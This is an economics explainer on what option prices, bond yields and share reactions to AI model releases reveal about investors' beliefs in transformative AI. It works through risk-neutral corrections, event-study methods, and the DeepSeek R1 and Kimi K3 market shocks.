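For a crash of the whole market, k is almost certainly above 1. In a crash, investors lose money, some lose their jobs, and sellers of crash insurance have to pay out when money is scarce. Sellers charge extra for this, so option prices tend to overstate the odds of a crash. Walter, Zimmer and Ulrich (2026), in *Taming the Option Factor Zoo*, found some evidence that investors care about extreme outcomes in this way. They tested whether 20 measures taken from option prices help to explain the returns on US shares from 2004 to 2023,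 after allowing for 160 other factors. Eight did, mainly measures of sudden jumps and extreme outcomes, and four of those eight passed a stricter test.

A fall in one company's shares, by contrast, may leave most people no poorer. Nvidia's shares fell by about 7% over the three trading days that began with Jensen Huang's resignation, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). Few households had to cut their spending as a result, so k is close to 1 for a fall like that.

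Economists disagree about whether k is above or below 1 for an AI boom. In an ordinary boom, investors are richer, so an extra dollar matters less to them and option prices understate the odds. But if AI takes away their incomes while share prices soar, an extra dollar matters more and option prices overstate the odds. If investors like long shots, that would also raise call prices, making a boom look more likely than they believe it is.

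### Estimating the value of a dollar

The most direct correction is to assume a formula for how much investors value money. A common one makes the value of a dollar proportional to S^(−a), where S is the level of the share index at expiry and a is investors' risk aversion. If f(S) is the risk-neutral density, the real-world density is

S^a × f(S) ÷ c

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If a is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much after the index has doubled as it would be if the index had not moved, so the correction raises the probability of doubling fourfold relative to the probability of no change. Economists disagree about a. The formula also assumes that investors are rich whenever the index is high, and for an AI boom that is the very point in dispute.

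Another correction compares past option prices with what happened next. If risk-neutral probabilities were accurate, a share index would end up in the worst 10% of the outcomes implied by option prices about 10% of the time. If it did so only 4% of the time, an analyst would lower a 10% probability today to 4%. Researchers at the Bank of England published such a method in 2012, and Entropic Thoughts' *Nvidia Stock Crash Prediction* gives the curve they fitted to a share index. On that curve, a 10% chance of a large loss becomes about 4%, and a 10% chance of a large gain becomes about 8%.

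This method needs many past outcomes of the kind the analyst wants to predict, and nobody has yet seen an AI transformation. Even for ordinary events, long-dated options provide very few independent cases. Walter and colleagues get more data by measuring the ratio between implied and actual price swings over single days. They then apply that ratio to longer periods, which they call "a strong assumption".

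The economist Ian Martin avoided both a formula for the value of money and a long price history. In 2017 he showed that, under fairly general conditions,

expected market return − safe return ≥ risk-neutral variance of the market's return ÷ (1 + safe return)

The right-hand side is roughly the square of implied volatility. One-month options on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, averaged an implied volatility of 12.5% in December 2025, according to Options Analysis Suite's *SPX Options History* (2025). That implies a risk premium of at least 1.6 percentage points a year. On 20 November 2026, a day of unusual stress, Options Analysis Suite's *S&P 500 Index (SPX) Options Chain* (2026) put implied volatility at 30.3%, which implies a premium of at least 9 points a year over the following month.

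Martin's bound is a minimum for the market's average return, so it doesn't directly give the odds of a boom. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth sufficiently less to investors when the market does well. If an AI boom made investors poorer, that assumption could fail, and the true premium could be below the bound.

Stephen Ross, another economist, proposed in 2015 to recover beliefs from option prices alone. His method divides the possible conditions of the economy into a list of states and uses the price, in each state i, of a dollar paid in state j one period later:

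priceᵢⱼ = δ × (vⱼ/vᵢ) × pᵢⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of a dollar in state j, pᵢⱼ is the real-world probability of moving from state i to state j, and δ is a discount for waiting. Ross proved that only one set of probabilities fits a complete table of such prices.

The table must include the prices that would hold in states the economy isn't in now. Analysts estimate them from options with different expiry dates, assuming that the table never changes. Nobody has traded options in an economy transformed by AI, so the table's row for that state would be guesswork. The proof also requires that the economy can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent transformation. Later critics showed that Ross's method gives wrong probabilities when shocks have permanent effects on growth.

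### Long-dated calls on the S&P 500

The most discussed attempt to infer the odds of an AI boom from option prices is a forum post from early 2025, Sapphire's *Tail SP 500 Call Options*. With the S&P 500 near 6,100, Sapphire recommended calls with strikes of 10,000 to 12,000 that expired at the end of 2028, 2029 or 2030. Sapphire estimated that a 12,000 call expiring at the end of 2028 would pay 100 times its price if the index reached 14,000 by then.

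That call would pay $2,000, so it must have cost about $20. According to the post, prices halved with each 1,000-point rise in the strike, so the price would have dropped by about $14 between strikes of 11,500 and 12,500. Dividing that drop by the 1,000-point gap and adjusting for interest gives a risk-neutral probability of about 1.7% that the index would end above 12,000. One commenter calculated 1.8% and compared it with the 4.3% of past four-year periods in which the index had doubled.

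The comparison makes the calls look cheap, but the historical figure of 4.3% is weak evidence because it comes from four of about 93 overlapping periods. Year-end index levels show that three of the four came during the internet boom of the 1990s and the other during the recovery from the Great Depression. The figure therefore reflects two episodes, one of which began after share prices had collapsed.

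Adjusting for risk can close the gap anyway. With the formula above, a bell curve for returns and a volatility of about 14%, the 1.8% becomes 3.5% if risk aversion (a) is 1, 6.3% if it is 2, and 10.7% if it is 3. Investors who believed the historical 4.3% would have paid the observed price if their risk aversion was a little over 1, which is low by most economists' standards. But if a boom would make a dollar three times as valuable to them, as it roughly does in the main version of *Hedging the Singularity*, the same price implies that they put the chance of a boom at only about 0.6%. The option price is compatible with all of these beliefs, so we can't conclude from it that investors had overlooked AI.

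Trading costs make the result even less certain. One commenter on Sapphire's post, who had some experience with options, described the gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices as "extremely wide". If buyers offer $15 for a call and sellers ask $25, the midpoint is $20, but buying at the asking price costs 25% more. The gap averaged 9.47% across all S&P 500 options on 20 November 2026, and it tends to be wider for distant expiries and high strikes.

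Taxes may hold the price down too. American holders of these options owe tax on their gains each year, even if they haven't sold. Options on SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, are exempt from this rule, but at the time they ran only to the end of 2027 and had no strikes above the equivalent of 9,000. Investors who pay the tax may therefore offer less for a long-dated index call than their beliefs would justify, though many pension funds and foreign investors don't have to pay it.

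Buyers can also profit without the boom. The commenter put the price of a 10,000 call for December 2029 at about $170, with an implied volatility of 14.9%, and calculated that it would be worth $370 if that volatility rose to 20%, even with the index unchanged. Some buyers may have expected other investors to become more excited about AI, without having a firm view on where the index would be in 2029.

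The index has risen since then, but less time remains. Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, reported the record close of 6 October. By the close on 4 December, the index had fallen to 7,297, according to Xinhua. To reach 12,000 by December 2028, it would have to grow by about 28% a year from that level, compared with 19% a year when Sapphire wrote.

The table gives estimates of what two of the calls were worth on 4 December, using the Black-Scholes formula with an interest rate of 4.8% and dividends of 1.2%. One estimate keeps volatility at 15%, close to its level in early 2025. The other uses the volatility that Options Analysis Suite reported on 20 November for options with strikes near the current index level.

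| Call | Price in early 2025 | Estimate with 15% volatility | Estimate with November volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike 10,000, December 2029 | $170 | $251 | $442 (at 19.5%) |
| Strike 12,000, December 2028 | About $20 | $17 | $72 (at 19.8%) |

The estimates in the last column are probably too high, because calls with very high strikes usually have lower implied volatilities and 20 November was a very stressful day. The risk-neutral chance that the index ends 2028 above 12,000 is 1.8% with the lower volatility and 5.0% with the higher one. So after almost two years of rapid AI progress, the odds of reaching 12,000 by then implied by options may be about the same as they were at the start.

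### Why options on single shares cost more

When Sapphire wrote, Nvidia's shares cost $147, and a call with a strike of $300 for January 2027 cost about $14. The call would have paid only about ten times its price if the shares tripled. Microsoft's shares cost $446, and a $640 call for December 2027 would have paid about 20 times its price if they tripled. Calls on the index would have paid 55 or 100 times their price if it rose to 14,000, which is much less than a tripling.

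The Nvidia call's price implies a volatility of about 50%, against 13% to 15% for the index calls. Much of this difference is reasonable, because single shares move more than an index, where some companies' gains partly offset others' losses, and an index of 500 companies has never tripled in two years. The price of the $300 Nvidia call implies about an 11% risk-neutral chance that the shares would more than double by January 2027, about the same as the $275 and $280 calls implied in mid-2024 for December 2026.

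The two kinds of option also pay out in different circumstances. Nvidia can double because AI companies keep buying chips, whether or not AI does much for the rest of the economy. The S&P 500 usually doubles only if many companies gain, so calls on the index are closer to a bet on economy-wide change. They are still partly a bet on the largest companies, because a company that makes up 7% of the index would alone lift it by 63% if its value grew tenfold.

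Some buyers argue that option sellers underestimate how closely shares would move together in an AI boom. If most companies gained at once, their movements wouldn't cancel out and the index would swing much more than usual. The argument is plausible, but AI could also destroy many companies while enriching a few, and then the index might hardly move.

An option's payoff also depends on what investors believe when it expires. A call expiring in 2028 could pay a lot if investors became convinced that year that AI would transform the economy in the 2030s, and it could expire worthless if transformative AI arrived in 2028 but investors doubted that listed companies would profit from it.

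### The chance that Nvidia falls below $100

Entropic Thoughts estimated the chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $100 on at least one day in 2026. They cost about $185 at the time. The estimate uses a binomial model, in which the share price each day is multiplied by either e^σ or e^(−σ). The risk-neutral probability of a rise is

(e^r − e^(−σ)) / (e^σ − e^(−σ))

where r is the daily interest rate and σ is the daily volatility. Entropic Thoughts chose a σ of 3.1% to match the price of a $100 call for December 2026, simulated 5,000 price paths, and counted how many crossed $100. About 24% did. The Bank of England's curve lowered this to 14%, and the author settled on 10% as a matter of judgement.

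A share can touch $100 in June and be back at $150 by December, so the chance of touching a price is always at least as high as the chance of ending below it. In a simple model the difference is large. Once the share price has fallen to $100, it is about as likely to finish above that level as below it, so for every path that ends below $100 there is roughly one that touches $100 and recovers. The call's price implies a risk-neutral chance of only about 14% that Nvidia would end the period below $100. (This happens to equal the corrected figure for touching $100.)

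The Bank's curve is for end prices, so strictly it should not be applied to the 24%. Correcting the 14% chance of ending below $100 gives about 6%, and doubling that gives about a 13% chance of touching $100, so applying the curve directly to the 24% made little difference. A more serious objection is that the Bank fitted the curve to an index. Falls in the index hurt most investors, but a fall in Nvidia might not, so the correction may be too large.

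The call price is also a poor source for these odds. The call cost $92.90, but about $90 of that was the share price minus the discounted strike, and only the remaining $2.70 or so depended on the chance of a fall below $100. If the call price was off by one dollar, the chance of ending below $100 could have been 10% or 17% rather than 14%. A put with the same strike would have been a better guide, because its whole price depends on that chance.

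Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October and dropped as low as $124.50 in November, before rebounding by nearly 38%, according to *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026). A bet that they would touch $130 would have paid, but a bet that they would end November below that price would have lost. On 4 December they still had to fall by 28% to reach $100 before the end of the year.

The slide does support one part of the blog post's reasoning. A model with Nvidia's 2025 volatility gave a 23% chance of a fall to $130 but almost no chance of a fall to $100. Entropic Thoughts rejected the second figure because volatility would probably be higher if Nvidia had already fallen that far. On 20 November, with Nvidia near its low, the S&P 500's implied volatility was more than twice its December 2025 average.

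### Prices of short-term protection

OptionMetrics, a company that sells option data, built a crash measure for the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them technology or AI firms. Their shares had risen by about 46% since the "Liberation Day" market fall of April 2025, while the rest of the index had risen by about 15%. The measure divides the price of an option that expires in five days by the forward price of the share, the price agreed today for later delivery. OptionMetrics also removed the regular jumps around earnings reports. For most of 2025 the measure moved closely with the same measure for the whole index, but in October it rose while the index measure stayed fairly flat.

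OptionMetrics interprets the increase as growing anxiety about a crash in the biggest AI shares. That is possible, but the options it uses protect against quite small losses. They have a delta of 30, which means their price changes by about 30 cents when the share price changes by $1, and they have roughly a 30% chance of paying anything. For a share with a volatility of 40%, a five-day put with this delta starts to pay after a fall of only 2% to 3%. Its price rises when investors expect bigger daily swings in either direction, even if they think a crash is no more likely. The price also includes whatever extra amount sellers demand for providing protection, so the measure is not a probability.

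The Bank of Canada said in its *Financial Stability Report 2026* that technology made up nearly as much of the S&P 500's value as at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing*. It warned that a fall in the share prices of the few large firms behind AI spending would pull broader indexes down sharply. The warning is about how much damage a crash would do, and high concentration is poor evidence of how likely a crash is.

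Options with only a few days left can be dominated by a single announcement. Before Nvidia's results in August 2026, option prices implied a move of 5.4% in either direction on the following day, worth about $280 billion. To work out such a figure, an analyst subtracts the movement expected on ordinary days from the total. Suppose options with five trading days left have an implied volatility of 56% and the share normally moves by 2% a day. Variance, the square of volatility, adds up across days, so

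variance on earnings day = 0.56² × 5/252 − 4 × 0.02² ≈ 0.0046

where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The square root is 6.8%, and under a bell curve the average move is about 80% of that, or 5.4%.

Nvidia actually rose by 8.7%, according to *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour* (Phillips, 2026). Under a bell curve, a move at least that large would happen about one time in five, so options had not necessarily mispriced the risk. Chris Murphy of the trading firm Susquehanna pointed out that actual moves had repeatedly been smaller than the implied ones over the previous two years. This would be expected if option buyers pay a premium for protection, but with only eight reports in two years, it could also be chance.

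In November options implied a larger move, of 7% to 8.5%, although Nvidia's shares had moved by an average of 4.0% after the previous eight reports. Phillips noted that the November report was the company's first since Huang had resigned, and investors were waiting for news of a successor. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS 2* (2026) reported that the results were better than expected and the shares opened higher, but then fell below their previous close.

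The implied move for a single day mostly reflects uncertainty about quarterly sales, the company's forecast and, in November, its management. Uncertainty about AI over several years mainly affects the prices of longer-dated options. At an annual volatility of 50%, Nvidia's variance over two years is 0.5, and eight earnings days like the one in August would account for about 7% of it.

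## How markets react to AI model releases on average

Option prices show how large a price move investors expect from an announcement, and an event study measures the move that follows. An event study of AI model releases can show how investors respond to news about the technology itself. Many other things also move prices on release days, so analysts average over many releases.

### How an event study works

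The analyst starts with a list of dates. For each date, the analyst estimates the share's normal return, usually from its past relation to the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β is the share's beta, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The estimates should come from a period before the event, so that the event cannot affect them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which covers 65 model releases, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each one.

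The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. The analyst adds up the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the news. In this invented example, α is 0.1% and β is 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Share's return | Normal return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before release | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Release day | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Day after | −0.2% | −0.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |

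The share gained about 4.5% over the three days, but the abnormal return was only 2.4%.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain the result. If abnormal returns typically vary by 2.5% a day, they vary by about 4.3% over three days (2.5% × √3), so an abnormal return of 2.4% after a single release could easily be chance. An average of 2.4% over 30 separate releases would be much stronger evidence, because chance would typically move that average by only 0.8% (4.3% ÷ √30).

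### Only surprises move prices

Suppose a share is worth 120 if a developer releases a strong new model this month and 100 if it doesn't. Investors who see a 90% chance of a release will pay 118, ignoring risk and interest. When the model arrives, the price rises by only 2, although the release adds 20 to the share's value. If p is the probability investors gave the event and V is what it adds, then

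price change = (1 − p) × V

A share price would rise by 2 after a release that adds 20 to the share's value and that investors thought 90% likely, or after one that adds 10 and that they thought 80% likely. Analysts seldom know these probabilities, so they can't tell whether a small reaction followed an unimportant release or an expected one. In the first case, news that the developer had abandoned the model would be easier to detect, because it would lower the price by 18.

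Investors also have expectations about how good a model will be. If they are right on average, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases, and the average price change could be close to zero even if every release moves prices. Analysts can avoid this problem by averaging the size of the price changes regardless of direction. They can also use something other than prices, such as published forecasts of AI progress, to sort the releases into good and bad news.

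### Leaks, overlaps and the choice of dates

Some investors learn about a model before its release. Andrews and Farboodi, who studied how bond yields move around releases, note that the AI evaluator METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that a prediction market on the timing of GPT-5 began to move four days before the release. Investors can also react late, as when Nvidia's shares plunged a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. A longer window around the release captures early and late reactions, but also the effects of more unrelated news.

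The Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates, holds eight scheduled meetings a year, about one every 31 trading days. A window of 15 trading days on each side of a release covers 31 trading days, so it nearly always includes a meeting. The meeting adds noise to each measurement, and it would bias the average if developers tended to release models at a particular point between meetings.

Releases also overlap. On 27 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, investors were still digesting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier. Both studies deal with this by using a regression:

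change in yield on day t = sum of α(t − τ) over nearby release dates τ + other news

The coefficient α(3), for example, is the average effect three trading days after a release. The change on 27 February is α(0) for GPT-4.5 plus α(3) for Claude, plus the effects of other nearby releases. Adding up the coefficients gives the average total effect of a release over the window. The method assumes that every model has the same effect a given number of trading days from its release and that the effects of different releases add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

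Finally, analysts have a lot of freedom in choosing dates. A company may announce a model, offer a preview and open it to everyone on three different days. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their study, Andrews and Farboodi moved Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024 and Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to January 2025. They also replaced OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with its September preview. Each change is defensible, but none of the three new 31-day windows overlaps the one it replaced. An analyst who tried ten unrelated versions of a test would have a 40% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level, even if releases had no effect.

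### Bond yields around 15 release dates

US government bonds (Treasuries) make fixed payments, so their prices mainly reflect the return investors require rather than the profits they expect. In standard theory, good news about AI raises expected growth, which raises this return.

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points) on average between 15 trading days before a major AI model release and 15 trading days after it. The paper used 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model, from Google's Bard to OpenAI's o1. For a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, a 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price by about 3%.

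In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi switched to the median, which a single extreme event cannot distort. The median fall in yields was still more than 10 basis points for most of the bonds they studied. The fall began two to five days before the release, and yields were still lower 15 trading days afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, and on corporate bonds fell similarly.

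To test whether this was chance, they drew 15 random dates from the same two years, calculated the median change in yields, and repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect. It was 0.038 for 30-year Treasuries and 30-year TIPS, but 0.150 for ten-year Treasuries. Leaving out any single date produced similar falls, which matters because GPT-4 and Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The evidence from 2024 alone was much weaker.

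Unexpectedly, yields moved by ordinary amounts around AI model releases, but mostly downwards. If releases carry important news, yields should move more than usual, in either direction. The results call for caution because investors who kept being surprised in the same direction should have adjusted their expectations. A small sample of ordinary moves can also lean one way by luck.

### What lower yields might say about investors' beliefs

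Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall with a model in which one typical investor sets all prices. In simplified form,

yield = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" − allowance for uncertainty

where γ again measures the response to expected growth. "Doom" is human extinction, and "bliss" is an economy so rich that nothing is scarce. In both cases a bond's payment is worthless, because nobody is alive to spend it or nobody needs it. Investors who fear doom or hope for bliss therefore demand a higher yield, and bond prices cannot distinguish between the two.

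Greater uncertainty about growth would make investors save more and so lower yields. Because errors in a growth forecast compound over time, this effect should be larger for payments further in the future. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields for different future periods fell by similar amounts, so they concluded that uncertainty was not the main cause of the fall. The remaining explanations are lower expected growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both.

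In the September version, the average release lowered the combined effect of these two terms by 0.208 percentage points. If the whole drop came from growth and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.104 points per release. If it all came from doom and bliss, investors cut their estimate of the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.208 points.

Added up over the 15 dates, these effects imply that investors either cut their forecast of yearly growth by 1.56 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 3.12 points. Since a probability can't be negative, the second would require an initial chance of at least 3.12% a year, or about 27% over ten years. Changes this large are hard to believe, even allowing for overlapping windows, which make the totals count some falls twice, and for news between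 releases, which could have pushed beliefs back up.

### Why yields might fall while AI shares boom

The pessimistic reading is still compatible with the soaring prices of AI shares over the same period if AI companies profit mainly by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, which may add little to growth. Farboodi suggested in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that investors may expect AI to displace workers and increase inequality, so that total consumption doesn't grow. She added that the study has no specific evidence for this.

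Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca points out that the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the people who own AI shares. Suppose AI news raises expected growth for the whole economy from 2% to 3%, but bond buyers expect their own consumption growth to drop from 2% to 1%. If γ is 2, yields fall by two percentage points despite the higher expected growth in the economy. *Hedging the Singularity*, discussed earlier, has a similar mechanism, in which households that fear becoming poorer value both AI shares and safe payments more highly.

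Bond yields could also fall because rich households save a larger share of their income. If AI makes shareholders richer, they may put some of their extra savings into bonds, which could lower yields even if no one expects to become poorer.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that AI-driven growth would improve the US government's finances and make Treasuries safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against a US government default followed no clear pattern around releases. If the government alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened after good news about AI, but it didn't.

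Investment data also suggest optimism. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI companies' spending plans imply expected long-run growth of about 7% a year and raise the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point. AI could have raised yields overall while particular releases lowered them, so these estimates don't contradict a fall in yields around releases. But they make it harder to conclude from the bond results that investors expect AI to slow growth.

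### A larger sample

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a new version of their paper with 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They dropped DeepSeek, added the regression for overlapping releases, and tried a window of 30 trading days on each side of each release date.

They sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13. The table's p-values are corrected for the number of bonds tested. The random-date test draws dates from within each year, because releases became more frequent. The time-shift test keeps the real release dates but moves the yield data up to 199 trading days earlier or later, which preserves how releases cluster. This test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release,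 so the time-shift rows cover only the first 22 dates.

| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| First 22, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster progress, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster progress, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower progress, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

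Yields fell around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and hardly moved around the others, so disappointment with AI progress is an unlikely cause of the fall. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a rank correlation tests the link between forecasts and yields more directly. With the shorter window, yields tended to fall more the further a release brought the forecast forward, with a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries. With the longer window, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

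Oddly, yields didn't rise when progress seemed slower. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones.

All three versions of the paper imply a fall in the perceived yearly chance of doom or bliss, but its size varies. The fall was 0.132 points per release in the first version, which mistakenly used results from a different sample. It was 0.208 in the second and 0.098 in the third.

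### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, meaning that the developer does not publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and run or modify it. Björkegren added open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases up to August 2025.

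Yields moved in opposite directions. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, with p-values in brackets.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | −17.6 basis points (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |
| TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

The TIPS results matter more for beliefs about growth, because ordinary yields also change with expected inflation, but they are weaker. 30-year TIPS yields were down 7 to 10 basis points for closed releases (p-values from 0.03 to 0.16) and up 7 to 9 for open ones (p-values from 0.08 to 0.19), depending on which of the later days in the window Björkegren used. These p-values are slightly too low. When Björkegren tried the method on random dates, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time.

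Combining the two groups nearly cancels the effect. Weighted by the number of releases, the average change is about −3 basis points for Treasuries and about −2 for TIPS. Björkegren's own pooled regression found no significant change. The conclusion that AI releases lower yields therefore depends on including only closed models. Combining the groups also removes most of the large cumulative change in beliefs that seemed implausible.

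Markets' opposite reactions to open and closed models are hard to explain as news about how fast AI is advancing, because both kinds of model use similar technology. Open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push yields up. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely.

It could also be a coincidence. Björkegren split the releases in several other ways, and the more splits an analyst tries, the more likely one is to look important by chance. The difference for Treasuries is strong enough to remain significant after a reasonable correction for this, but the one for TIPS might not be.

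Andrews and Farboodi emphasise the split between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, but Björkegren found no consistent difference between the two groups. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the faster-progress releases, but the result was less statistically significant. With only a few dozen releases, many of them weeks or days apart, the data may not be able to settle which split is right.

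### Share prices

The evidence for shares is weaker. MIT Sloan reported that the S&P 500 rose modestly after the releases in the 2025 sample. In the larger sample, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. Björkegren found lower returns for the S&P 500 and five large technology companies around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but many of these differences were not statistically significant.

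The study found no clear reaction, but releases could have raised Nvidia's share price by several percent on average without the study detecting it. Nvidia's shares typically move by about 3% a day, so they typically move by about 23% over a 61-day window. Even an average over 30 separate windows would have a typical error of about 4%, and the error is larger when windows overlap.

Short windows and comparisons between companies reduce this noise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* uses windows of two to six trading days around 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by others, and reports that the shares most sensitive to changes in AI use outperformed the least sensitive. Comparing companies removes the effect of news that moves all shares equally, including any effect AI has on the whole market. The comparison can therefore show which firms investors expect to gain from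 a new model, but not whether they expect faster economic growth.

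## Three market shocks and what they reveal

The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% when investors reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and by 1.5% again after another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Nvidia's shares fell by 17.0% the first time but only 4.6% the second, while shares in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, fell by 35.1% after Kimi K3. Different explanations for a market fall predict different losers, so an analyst can often learn more from which firms fell than from how far the index fell.

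### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 as an open model on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. DeepSeek said that training the base model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Some analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures.

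Most of the reaction came a week later, on Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, linked the loss to doubts about how many top chips a leading model needs, which is one of at least three possible explanations.

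| Explanation | Chipmakers | Companies that sell AI models | Companies that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs fewer chips than investors thought | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| A cheap rival takes business from AI developers | Little change | Fall | Rise |
| AI is worth less than investors thought | Fall | Fall | Fall |

The next table gives some of the returns that Taboga collected for the two Chinese models. They run from the close on the first date to the close on the last, so the DeepSeek column covers one trading day and the Kimi column covers two.

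| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

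For DeepSeek, the first explanation fits best. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss alone accounts for more than one percentage point of the 1.5% fall, and the rest of the index hardly moved. Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips and gave away its own leading models, gained 1.9%. But Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell access to models, lost value, so investors may also have worried about competition.

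If the third explanation were right, companies that use AI would also have lost, but they seem to have gained. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, counted how often US companies mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. About a fifth mentioned it at least once, and most of those said they already used it. Between 21 and 28 January 2025, their abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than those of other firms, after allowing for industry, size and other differences. Large AI providers and makers of computers and electronics, which Zhao looked at separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

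The gains were larger for small, young and cash-poor firms, which find closed models hardest to afford, and for firms with secrets to protect, which can run an open model on their own machines. Firms that had mentioned generative AI kept outperforming over the following month, so the gains don't look like a brief overreaction. But investors who were leaving chip shares may simply have moved into other companies associated with AI. Zhao estimates the total gain at $200 billion by applying the 1.2% to the combined value of all 733 firms that had mentioned generative AI. This is probably too high, because large firms make up most of that value and the effect was stronger in small ones.

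### Did chip demand fall?

Cheaper AI reduces the demand for chips only if people don't use much more of it. Suppose the computing needed for each task drops to a tenth and prices drop in proportion. Total computing is then

10^ε × 1/10 = 10^(ε − 1)

times its old level, where ε is the price elasticity, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. If ε is 0.7, total computing halves. If ε is 1.3, it doubles, a result known as the Jevons paradox.

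Demand for chips has grown sharply since January 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and has since reached $115.8 billion. Taboga also reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many different models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of this traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold.

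These figures don't prove that DeepSeek increased the demand for chips, because AI agents, which use a lot of computing, spread over the same period and might have increased it anyway. They also don't prove that investors were foolish to sell. A 17% fall makes sense if investors had come to see a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half as much as they had thought, even though a risk like that comes to nothing two times out of three.

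### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model came third on a performance index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running the firm's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open model until then.

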